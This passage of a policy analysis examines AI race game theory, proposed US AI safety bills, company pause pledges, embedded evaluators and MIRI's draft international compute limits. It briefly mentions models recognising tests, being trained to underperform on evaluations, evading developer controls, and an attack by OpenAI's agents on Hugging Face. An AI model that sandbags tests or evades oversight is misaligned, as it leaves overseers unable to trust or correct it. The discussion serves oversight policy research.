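where *W* is the value of winning and *D* is how bad doom would be. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. Above the threshold the game is a stag hunt, in which each side wants to cooperate as long as the other does.

This is good news for agreements but does not rescue the lone stop. Take a 30% risk of doom, with winning worth 1, losing worth −1 and doom worth −9. Stopping while the other side builds gives an expected value of

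0.7 × (−1) + 0.3 × (−9) = −3.4.

If both build and each has an even chance of winning, the value is −2.7. Each side would rather race than stop alone, but both would much prefer that neither builds, which gives them a value of zero.

That result depends on the assumption that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. The author acknowledged in a reply to a reader that the game changes if the loser's AI can cause one too. If each system independently has a 30% chance of causing doom, the risk when both sides build rises to 51% and the value of building falls to about −4.6, so stopping is better even if the other side continues.

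### When every developer adds to the danger

Gan's model of competing companies is of this second kind. In it, three identical companies each contribute a third of the total hazard. When one of them almost stops its capability research, the others cut the share of their computing power they devote to such research from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. This reduction is 27% of what the same restriction would achieve if it applied to all three.

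Most of this gain doesn't depend on the rivals' response. If they kept racing at full speed, the total hazard would be about

⅔ × 1.386 + ⅓ × 0.06 ≈ 0.94,

which corresponds to a 61% chance of catastrophe. The company lowers the risk by 14 points simply by no longer creating its share of it, and its rivals' slowdown removes about 4 more.

A company deciding for itself would still not stop. Gan calculates how much a month's delay must reduce the total hazard before a company accepts it. For three companies bound by one rule, a reduction of 0.0025 is enough, because delay costs them only the interest on later profits. A company in a race bears a third of the hazard, so it needs three times that reduction to make up for the interest. It also wants compensation for its worse chance of becoming the market leader. The total is

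3 × 0.0025 + 0.075 ≈ 0.083,

or 33 times as much. A company could therefore refuse a delay that would be well worth it for the industry as a whole, let alone for everyone else.

This disagreement about where the danger comes from matters as much as any number in the break-even example. If disaster comes from whichever system first becomes powerful enough to seize control, another company takes the place of one that stops. But every company that stops removes some of the danger if disaster comes from escapes, thefts and accidents along the way. The incidents of 2026 were of this second kind, and they happened at more than one company.

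### More companies, and commitments that rivals believe

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that each divide a limited budget between speed and safety. In the model, when the same total resources are spread over more companies, more of those resources go to speed and the outcome becomes more dangerous.

When more than a critical number of companies compete, they keep racing even though reaching artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most mental tasks) has a negative expected value for them. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. More money per company always speeds up the race, but it makes the outcome safer when there are few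 companies and more dangerous when there are many.

In the model, slowing down alone looks more promising than the first premise would suggest. If one company can convincingly commit to going slower and spending more on safety, its competitors should slow down too, because they have less to fear from being a little late. Even a small response would help. In the break-even example, if reduced pressure raised the rival's success rate from 60% to 65%, the required chance of a general slowdown would fall from 57% to 50%.

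The commitment has to be believable, though. Anthropic has already withdrawn most of one pause promise, so rivals would have good reason to doubt a new one that the company could also rewrite.

There is some evidence that people respond to each other in this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. Participants' unsafe choices depended on how they had started, what their opponent did, their fear of falling behind and their appetite for risk. If companies behave similarly, both early restraint and early corner-cutting could spread.

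### Waiting for safety to catch up

Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* comes closest to modeling a conditional stop, because its companies can stop and restart at any time. Two companies each choose a speed between 0 and 1, while safety advances at a fixed speed *g*. There is no risk of disaster as long as the more capable company stays at or below the level that safety has reached. Above that level, both companies face a risk of disaster that would end their profits for good.

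A company's profits grow at a rate *α* with its own capability and shrink at a rate *β* with its rival's. The outcome depends on how the danger of racing, modeled as a constant hazard, compares with two cutoffs.

| Hazard of racing | What the companies can settle on |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Both race |
| Between the cutoffs | Both race, or both keep pace with safety |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Both keep pace with safety |

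In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, with *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the hazard is 0.9. Each company's payoff is 0.345 if both race and 0.40, or 16% more, if both keep pace. A leader that waits alone, keeping pace while its rival never stops racing, gets 0.340, only about 1.5% less than if both race. Each company may still race because it fears the other will.

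Above the higher cutoff, the leader gains by waiting even if its rival never does. It avoids the danger until the rival catches up, and then it can resume. Anthropic's remaining promise to wait while it has a significant lead follows similar logic. A company that is behind doesn't avoid the danger by waiting, because the danger depends on the leader's models.

The model also gives a reason to be wary of long waits. If the leader is a distance *d* ahead of safety, safety takes *d*/*g* to catch up. When *d* is too large, both companies prefer to race even if each knows the other would wait, because waiting would lose them too much growth and leave them exposed to danger in the meantime. The rule that waits for understanding has the same problem, and there nobody knows the distance or the speed. In the model, safety advances at the same speed whatever the companies do, so it leaves out the main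 benefit of a stop, which is that a company could move people and computing power into safety research.

Restraint is harder to keep up when progress is hidden. If two companies can see each other's models only after release, one can race in secret and build a lead before the other reacts. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten this delay. Information helps here because the companies can respond to what they see by restarting, whereas it made things worse in Armstrong and colleagues' analysis.

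In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model a race in which stopping is permanent, and find that better information can also do harm. Each company would like to stop second, after confirming that its rival has stopped. Faster confirmation makes waiting for the rival less risky, so a moderate improvement in transparency can prevent an early stop that would otherwise have happened. When the companies trust each other too little, both race until there is a disaster.

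### A stop as a warning

In most of the models, everyone already knows how dangerous AI is. But people disagree widely about this, and a company that stopped could change their minds, because giving up revenue is harder to fake than a warning. Any company can announce that its technology is dangerous, and the announcement may even help to sell it. *We're Not Ready* makes a similar point about governments, predicting that an American moratorium would be a strong signal to other countries.

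Anthropic's six-week delay was a weak warning, because the company published no evidence of a new danger alongside it. A company that wanted to alarm its rivals would have to show what it had found, let outside researchers confirm it, and explain which fixes it had tried without success. It would also have to do this without helping anyone reproduce a dangerous capability.

Evidence of this kind has already changed one rival's position. Amodei cites the Hugging Face attack as one of two reasons he came to support a slower pace. He was responding to what OpenAI's agents had done, and perhaps hardly at all to OpenAI's decision to halt training, so publishing the evidence may matter more than halting. Halting would still show that the company believed its own evidence.

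### The duty not to impose the risk

The break-even example compares outcomes, but some people think a company is primarily responsible for the dangers it creates itself. If the careful developer succeeds 80% of the time, it exposes everyone to a 20% chance of catastrophe. Most of those people never agreed to that risk, and the fact that a rival might have exposed them to a 40% chance doesn't change this.

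A defender could compare the developer to a careful crew that offers to move explosives because a careless crew would otherwise do it. Most people would approve of the careful crew. But the comparison holds only if the explosives would be moved anyway and the offer doesn't make that happen sooner. A leading AI company does speed up the race, since its products attract investment and its progress puts pressure on the others. Its claim to be merely replacing a less careful developer gets weaker the more it does this.

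Amodei accepts a limit of this kind, since he has said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI could not be built. RogerDearnaley reports that Amodei has repeatedly put the chance of doom at around 15% to 25%. That is already far too high for someone who thinks a company must not impose such a risk on others, but it may be a reason to continue for someone who compares outcomes, provided the alternative is worse.

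### An excuse that every racer can use

Every developer can believe that it is the careful one. Suppose two rivals each think that they would succeed 80% of the time and that the other would succeed only 60% of the time. They can't both be right. If the true figure is 70% for both, each thinks that stopping would lower the chance of success by 20 percentage points, when it wouldn't lower it at all. Each also thinks that stopping is justified only if it has at least a 57% chance of causing a general slowdown, when any chance would be enough.

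Governments can reason the same way. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed unacceptable. It compares several powers taking that risk to a global game of Russian roulette. *Against Racing to AGI*, by Leonard Dung and a co-author, argues that even self-interest does not justify racing, and that people who think it does underestimate the risks, overestimate what the winner gains and neglect the alternatives.

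Any AI company can argue that it is safer than its competitors, and one of them may be right. But a company's confidence in its own care is poor evidence that it is the safest. Outside evaluators who could compare several companies by the same standard would provide better evidence.

A company can also show that it is sincere about the argument by saying in advance whose restraint it would match. Amodei's answer at the World Economic Forum was a loose promise of this sort. Anthropic's policy is more precise but has a stricter condition, because Anthropic promises to match its rivals' precautions only when every close competitor can make a strong safety case. A promise that took effect as soon as two or three named rivals accepted the same terms would be much easier to trigger, and no company would have to stop first.

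## Proposed US rules that would hold back every American developer

A company can avoid having to stop before its rivals by making its own restraint conditional on theirs. Congress could achieve the same thing by ordering every American developer to stop under the same conditions. In early December 2026, Congress had three bills before it that would give the government some power of this kind, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had each proposed industry-wide limits.

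### What changes when rivals wait together

When one company waits alone, its customers, staff and investors can move to a competitor. Under a common rule, American companies roughly keep their relative positions and earn much of the same revenue later. In Gan's model, companies under a common rule therefore accept delays that a company in a race would refuse.

A rule that binds every American developer also allows a longer wait. A lone company can wait only until its nearest rival catches up, usually within a few months. If all the American companies stop, they can wait until Chinese developers catch up, which might take as long as a year. Gan's example requires at least 17 months of safety research, so even that wait would be too short. American companies under such a rule still could not wait indefinitely for a research result without losing their lead.

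A common rule may also set the leader back more than the others. Suppose the leading company is two months ahead when it reaches a capability threshold that nobody yet knows how to pass safely. It has to stop, and the runner-up catches up two months later. If every company instead faces a three-month review and passes, the leader keeps its two-month lead. Leaders therefore have more to lose from a research milestone than from a fixed review period.

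### Three bills in Congress

The three bills have a similar structure, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). A new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones. None of the bills would override stronger state laws. A Senate draft reported in September would have overridden them, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

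Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3. It would create a licensing system requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, with independent organisations doing the evaluations. Under a licence, a model with unclear test results stays off the market until someone resolves the doubt, so the developer in effect has to prove that the model is safe. But the approval applies to release, so a developer waiting for it could apparently keep training stronger models and using them internally. The licence would therefore slow scaling mainly by delaying the revenue that pays for it.

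The Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act is a discussion draft from two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Developers would have to show that their models met government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The sponsors also want an emergency power to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger", according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

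The draft is also the only one of the three that deals directly with the speed of progress. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that tests AI models, limit how fast companies' AI capabilities grow or what goes into developing frontier models. CAISI could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues read as a power to ban fully automated AI research.

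Instead of requiring a milestone, a rule could limit how fast capabilities grow. On METR's measure, the length of task that models can complete doubles every 3.6 months. Suppose CAISI allowed task length to grow only fourfold a year, or one doubling every six months. American developers would then advance at 60% of their present speed (3.6/6). A foreign rival that kept up the old pace would gain 0.4 months on them every month, so a six-month lead would last 15 months and a twelve-month lead would last 30. The government could estimate how much of the lead would be lost before setting the limit, which it can't do when a rule makes developers wait for a research result. But under a growth limit, developers would keep advancing at the permitted speed whether or not safety research had produced anything.

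The largest weakness of the SAFE AI Act is its timetable. The emergency power would start almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months. If METR's trend continued for that long, the length of task would grow by a factor of

2^(18/3.6) = 32.

CAISI could end up setting its first limits for models that can do months of skilled work without help.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three. It sets no binding federal safety standards, so the power to block a model would presumably depend on the government finding the model dangerous. Trahan and a Republican, Jay Obernolte, introduced the original version on July 23 with four cosponsors from both parties, only seven weeks after its discussion draft, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the revised bill.

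The July version defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including both the original training and later substantial modifications, according to *FRONTIER Act section by section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026). Developers that had spent more on AI over the previous three years fell into higher tiers. Because the definition counts later modifications, it includes post-training, but it would still miss gains from letting a finished model compute for longer.

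### The bill Anthropic circulated

In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. It would have let the government block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The government would have had to prove its case in court, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

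Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine each company and its models. The companies could pay them, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk on the list would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.

Anthropic in 2025 and OpenAI in August 2026 both took precautions because they couldn't rule out a danger. A regulator could withhold a licence for the same reason. Under Anthropic's draft, that uncertainty would probably not be enough for the government to intervene, because it falls far short of proof of an imminent disaster. Anthropic had asked the government to meet a higher standard of proof than the company had used for its own precautions.

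In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it already was. An Anthropic spokesperson defended the draft as a version of policies the company had advocated since June, but Anthropic promised to rewrite the part that would have overridden some state laws.

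### Amodei's principles

Amodei went considerably further in an essay on November 30. He had proposed a three-step plan in September and thought the steps could overlap. Companies would first admit embedded evaluators. Companies and governments in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. The essay turned the domestic part of this plan into five principles for legislation, which Stanton (2026) sets out in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.

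- Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or put one into internal use, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed organisations would test frontier models for risks such as cyberattack and loss of control. The government could block releases, internal training and internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
- Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators with roughly the access of an employee.
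- A speed limit would prevent AI systems from improving themselves without human involvement, possibly through a waiting period before a much more capable model could help build later ones. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a small version of this.
- The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry, including by blocking models whose capabilities rise without matching gains in safety.

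These principles would make a stop much easier to impose than the October draft would. The government could act on an "unacceptable" risk even if it wasn't imminent, and could do so through an administrative process without first persuading a court. It could also stop training, which would limit scaling directly. Amodei wanted the process to have clear rules so that officials couldn't make arbitrary or secret decisions. In passages Mowshowitz quotes, he also thought that states should be free to go further in most areas and that complying with the law should not protect a company from lawsuits.

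The requirement for matching gains in safety comes closest to making scaling wait for alignment. It would be hard to apply because researchers have many measures of capability but no agreed measure of alignment. Suppose a new model can complete tasks twice as long as the last one could, while the share of planted flaws that auditors find rises from 80% to 90%. The auditors now miss half as many flaws, which might count as an equal gain. The new model may well be more dangerous than the old one, though, if it is also better at recognising tests or could do far more damage with the flaws they miss. Someone would have to decide how much safety each increase in capability requires, and Amodei's outline leaves that open.

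### Altman and Brockman's limits on intelligence

On the same day, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence can become relative to people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents these limits as a way to preserve human control while companies continue to build smarter AI. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew. To pass each threshold, a company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards.

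As a shared measure of progress they suggested perplexity, which OpenAI regards as its "closest approximation of model IQ", according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives each correct next word (or part of a word) a probability *p*, then

perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*).

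A model that always gave the correct word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, and a better model would score lower. Everyone would have to use the same text and divide it into words the same way, since both affect the score.

Perplexity is useful for comparing models after pretraining, but limits based on it could fail to control much of what they are meant to. A developer can make a model better at hacking or research through reinforcement learning, or by giving it more time to reason, without improving its prediction of ordinary text. A company held at a perplexity limit would have a strong reason to put its computing power into those methods. Perplexity also can't be compared directly with human intelligence, and Altman and Brockman left it to society to decide how large the gap should be.

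They didn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. But they did say the first limit should be based on whether people can still monitor what models do.

### Whether any proposal requires interpretability or alignment

| Proposal | What it could stop | What would allow work to proceed | Who has to make the case |
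|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Release of an advanced model | Government approval after an independent evaluation | The developer |
| SAFE AI Act | Release, or growth in capabilities beyond a set rate | Meeting government standards and keeping within the limits | Mostly the developer; the government in an emergency |
| FRONTIER Act | Models the government considers dangerous | No binding federal standard | Probably the government |
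| Anthropic's October draft | Release or use | No proof of an imminent risk on the list | The government, in court |
| Amodei's principles | Release, internal use and training | Acceptable risk, and safety gains that match gains in capability | Both, in a process not yet designed |
| Altman and Brockman's limits | Passing a capability threshold | Sufficient safeguards | The developer |

The provisions described by the sponsors and by Hashim and colleagues do not make interpretability or alignment evidence a condition for lifting a stop. The SAFE AI Act could lead to such a condition, because officials would write the safety standards later. They could, for example, require a developer to pass blind audits for planted flaws, or they could require only ordinary tests of behaviour, which a model may recognise as tests.

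Amodei's fifth principle and OpenAI's first threshold both depend on research into alignment or monitoring. OpenAI's threshold could lead to an interpretability requirement if models' written reasoning becomes too unreliable to monitor, since evaluators would then have to look at the models' internal activity. But requiring that people can still monitor a model is much weaker than requiring that scientists understand it. A developer might meet the monitoring requirement by slowing the model down or restricting its tools, without explaining how the model works.

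### Coordinated pausing without a law

Companies could also try to organise a joint stop themselves. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of GovAI, proposes a five-step scheme for doing this.

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails a set of tests, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause related work.
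4. Researchers analyse the dangerous capability, and the developers put precautions in place.
5. The developers resume once they have reached agreed safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett considered four ways of getting companies to take part. Companies could act voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement with each other, or all hire the same auditor and promise to pause if any of their models failed. Governments could also require participation. A shared auditor would apply one standard to everyone, and the companies would need to share less information directly with each other.

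OpenAI's summer halt went through roughly four of these steps but lacked the third, because nothing required its rivals to stop too. The halt also began with a real attack rather than a failed test, so a scheme triggered only by capability tests would have started too late.

The third step reduces the disadvantage to a company of reporting a dangerous result, because its rivals lose time as well. It also increases the amount of work lost to false alarms. If four companies each stop for a month because of one faulty test, the industry loses four company-months of work instead of one. The developers would need to define "related work" narrowly enough to limit that loss, but broadly enough that a rival couldn't develop the same capability by another method.

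Competition law is a serious obstacle to versions that rely on agreements between developers. The US Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Frontier developers that agree to hold back better products, even out of sincere concern for safety, may look much like manufacturers that agree to limit output.

In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a safety defence from a society of professional engineers that barred its members from competitive bidding. The society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court held that competitors can't justify such a restriction by arguing that competition itself is harmful. An agreement among AI companies to pause temporarily over one demonstrated danger might fare better, because they could present it as a technical safety standard and continue to compete in every other way. An open-ended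 agreement to stop scaling would be closer to the engineers' rule.

A company can lawfully pause on its own, and companies may generally lobby together for a law that binds them all. A promise to stop if named rivals accept the same terms is harder to classify, since the rivals' acceptance could turn it into an agreement. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. Congress could provide an exemption, or avoid the problem by ordering the pause itself.

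A bill introduced in July would offer limited protection. The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act would let AI companies share information about security threats and coordinate their responses, with safeguards against anti-competitive behaviour (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, 2026). That might help with the third step, when companies warn each other about a dangerous capability, but the bill doesn't clearly permit them to agree on when to train their next models.

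Companies might break even a lawful agreement. In his November essay, Amodei argued that self-regulation is not a complete solution, because one company's defection could endanger the public even if all the others behaved well.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Any joint stop requires a way to check whether companies are obeying it. Outsiders can see when a company releases a model but can't easily see what it is training, whereas evaluators embedded in the company could. Amodei wants these evaluators to check that the company follows its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of both the training process and finished models. He compares them to the supervisors that bank regulators sometimes place inside banks.

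Their task depends on the rule. Under a pause on training, they would look for unauthorised training runs. Under a limit on the share of computing power used for research, they would compare a company's records with what its machines were doing. The AI Futures Project points out that a company could evade such a limit by having an outside customer generate training data with its models and then buying the data back. It therefore proposes forbidding companies from buying AI-generated data or training on customers' data, and interviewing whistleblowers as a further check.

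Limiting capability growth also gives companies a reason to make their models underperform on tests. The project thinks evaluators could detect this by giving the model extra training on the tested tasks and by having AI auditors review the company's research for signs that it trained the model to underperform. A method similar to the first worked in the 2025 auditing game, with some false alarms.

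METR and Redwood Research discovered that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs. A team embedded at OpenAI could have noticed this sooner and kept checking after the company promised to fix it.

Access gives evaluators information but no power to stop a training run. To address this, the SAFE AI Act would have the government employ evaluators whose findings could lead to a blocking order. Independent organisations may attract more experienced staff than the government, but they depend more on the companies if the companies choose and pay them. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) called independent monitors one of the most promising suggestions he had heard and wanted a law requiring them at every AI company.

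### The White House, China and other objections

President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation and for a slowdown. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, but overriding a veto requires a two-thirds majority in each. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that a bipartisan bill was possible but unlikely. Shobita Parthasarathy, who studies public policy at the University of Michigan, was more hopeful that Republicans who had seen the consequences of inaction would cooperate.

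The administration seems less opposed to inspecting models than to slowing their development. Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act's approval system would formalise the administration's current approach, and the White House has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. A bill that requires testing before release may therefore be more likely to become law than one that limits capability growth, although only the limit would directly slow scaling.

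Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, objects that nobody knows what "pacing" the frontier means or how the government would enforce it. He expects governments to try it anyway and worries that they will adopt a badly designed version. The SAFE AI Act only partly answers his objection, since it would let CAISI set a limit without settling how to measure capabilities. Another bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would have CAISI track how well AI systems can research and develop later models, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. This could supply measurements needed for a limit, though the bill itself would not slow anyone down.

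Companies may also fear that officials with the power to block models will use it against firms they dislike. The AI Futures Project points out that officials have less room to do this if every company must devote the same minimum shares of its computing power to customers and safety research than if officials judge risk case by case. But such rules treat a company with excellent safety evidence the same as a company with none.

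The most important objection to a long stop is that China would continue developing AI. Amodei's response is to slow China by restricting exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, blocking Chinese companies' remote access to data centres, protecting model weights and research secrets, and cracking down on distillation (training a model on another model's outputs). If these measures worked, the United States could wait longer without losing its lead. Their effect is uncertain, and they would do less to slow Chinese developers who found better methods of their own.

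The AI Futures Project would also adjust the American rule according to what China does. The government would set the permitted risk at a level the United States could achieve while staying ahead of China, tighten the limit if China adopted similar regulation, and relax it if China sped up. Relaxing the limit could allow every American company to resume scaling before it had the safety evidence it was waiting for.

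## International agreements that end when safety is shown

An American rule can hold developers back only while China stays behind. A pause in the United States alone might last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, according to Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The group, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of superintelligence, expects that if China paused too, a developer elsewhere would catch up within a couple of years. A wait of unknown length therefore needs nearly every country to take part. Two proposals from late 2025 would prohibit superintelligence worldwide until people can show that it is safe.

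### The Statement on Superintelligence

On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, launched a one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence. The signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is a "broad scientific consensus" that developers would build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. According to Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), the institute defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists the political strategist Steve Bannon among the statement's backers.

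The statement bans one step and sets two conditions for lifting the ban, but it doesn't say who decides whether they have been met, and it has no escape clause. The ban is also narrower than those in most of the other proposals. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Mowshowitz explains that he signed it as a ban on actions with a substantial chance of directly producing superintelligence, and that ordinary AI work could continue. But nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so a developer might learn only afterwards that it had broken the ban.

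The signatories didn't specify how to measure either release condition. "Broad" consensus could mean 60% of AI researchers or 95% of alignment specialists, and the two groups may disagree. Public support is easier to measure, at least in countries with free polling. In the institute's own American poll, 64% thought that superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the current lack of regulation. But the signatories didn't specify which countries' publics would have to agree, or for how long.

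The policy analyst Dean Ball objected to the release condition more than to the ban. He wrote that he would have stayed silent if the signatories had simply said never to build superintelligence. He worried about the phrase "until proven safe" because he couldn't see how the research needed to prove safety would go ahead. He also thought enforcing the ban would take a global body with essentially unchecked power. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, was surprised because he had assumed the clause was there to win over people like Ball.

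Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that people rightly demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". That is a fair defence of stating a goal before working out the details. It helps less with the release condition, because someone has to decide when a temporary ban ends, and nobody expected the ban on child labour to end once experts declared the work safe.

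### What MIRI's draft would stop

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at MIRI published a much more detailed proposal, with fifteen articles and a commentary. The draft defines superintelligence as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The researchers would have preferred to limit capability directly, but nobody can measure it before training, so they limited the number of arithmetic operations a developer may use.

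| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | Developers need no approval |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing |
| More than 10²³ operations of further training on an existing model | Nobody may do it |
| More than 10²⁴ operations | Nobody may do it without a special exemption |

These limits are far below the frontier. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) cites an estimate that developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ by 2025. The July version of the FRONTIER Act set a higher threshold of 10²⁶. The draft agreement would therefore stop all new training at the frontier and set new models back by several years. Companies could keep running and selling the general-purpose models they already had.

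Limiting computing power alone would leave developers free to find better methods, so the draft also restricts research. It would ban work on training methods that greatly increase general capability or reduce the computing power it needs, on ways to spread training across unmonitored sites, and on better AI chips, unless officials classed the work as "controlled" and monitored it. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery, materials science and medical diagnosis, could continue. An international technical body could also exempt safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology from the training limits.

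Alignment and interpretability research would mostly be legal, and MIRI wants countries to use the halt for it. But it would be hard to separate this work from banned research. A researcher who works out how networks learn may also find a way to train them more cheaply, and officials would have to decide whether to let the work continue. Researchers also couldn't study models stronger than those that existed when the halt began, which would matter more the longer the halt lasted.

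### Checking chips and researchers

Governments could check the training limits because large training runs need thousands of specialised chips. Under the draft, any group of connected chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Countries would have 120 days to register these clusters and move them if necessary. Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. This is feasible because a few companies dominate production. TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors.

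At a declared site, inspectors could install cameras, measure power use and rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether the results match. They could also slow the connections between chips. Training needs chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does, so slow connections would let a company serve customers but not train models. If inspectors couldn't tell what a set of chips was doing, the operator would have to switch it off.

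The harder problem is hidden chips. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ useful operations a second under favourable conditions, so a cluster of *N* chips reaches the upper limit in about

10²⁴ / (*N* × 10¹⁵) = 10⁹/*N* seconds.

With 16 chips, that takes two years, compared with less than 12 days with 1,000 chips and under three hours with 100,000. Satellites can probably find sites with 10,000 chips or more, since these use a lot of power and give off heat. To find smaller ones, authorities would need sales records, interviews and informants. The draft aims to locate clusters above 1,000 chips within 10 days and the smallest within two years. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even the low figure would be enough for a hundred hidden clusters of 1,000.

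A government that suspected a hidden site could request an inspection at short notice, and the host country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. But the draft requires the agreement's Executive Council, initially the United States and China, to approve each inspection by consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own sites. A refusal would look suspicious, though, and both countries would keep using their own spies and satellites. If other pressure failed, the draft would permit cyberattacks or military strikes on facilities developing superintelligence, including those in countries that never signed.

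Research is harder to monitor than chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for officials to interview many of them, track their jobs and place auditors in the riskiest organisations. They also propose offering asylum to whistleblowers. They concede that a few researchers developing a new kind of AI on ordinary computers might escape notice.

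### How a fixed limit weakens

Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computing power. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed has fallen about threefold each year. If that continued, a run at the limit would after *t* years produce a model as capable as one that takes

10²⁴ × 3ᵗ

operations today. After five years, this is about 2.4 × 10²⁶, more than twice the threshold in the FRONTIER Act. The limit on paper would be unchanged, but it would allow far more capable models.

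The research restrictions are meant to slow this down. How well they would have to work depends on how long the wait lasts. The two lower rates in the table are invented for comparison.

| Yearly fall in the operations needed | After 5 years, a run at the limit matches | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold, as in the past | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | 5.9 × 10²⁸ | 3.5 × 10³³ |
| 1.5-fold | 7.6 × 10²⁴ | 5.8 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁷ |
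| 1.1-fold | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 6.7 × 10²⁴ |

A five-year halt could work despite some leaks, but a 20-year halt could not, because even if algorithms improved only 1.5-fold a year, the limit would become more than 3,000 times weaker. Progress is also uneven. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by an estimated factor of 7.2, which equals almost two years of the field's usual progress in one step.

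The technical body could lower the limit as algorithms improved, but it would then have to monitor smaller clusters. If algorithms kept improving at the historical rate, the 16-chip threshold would have to fall to a single H100 after about two and a half years, and eventually to consumer computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

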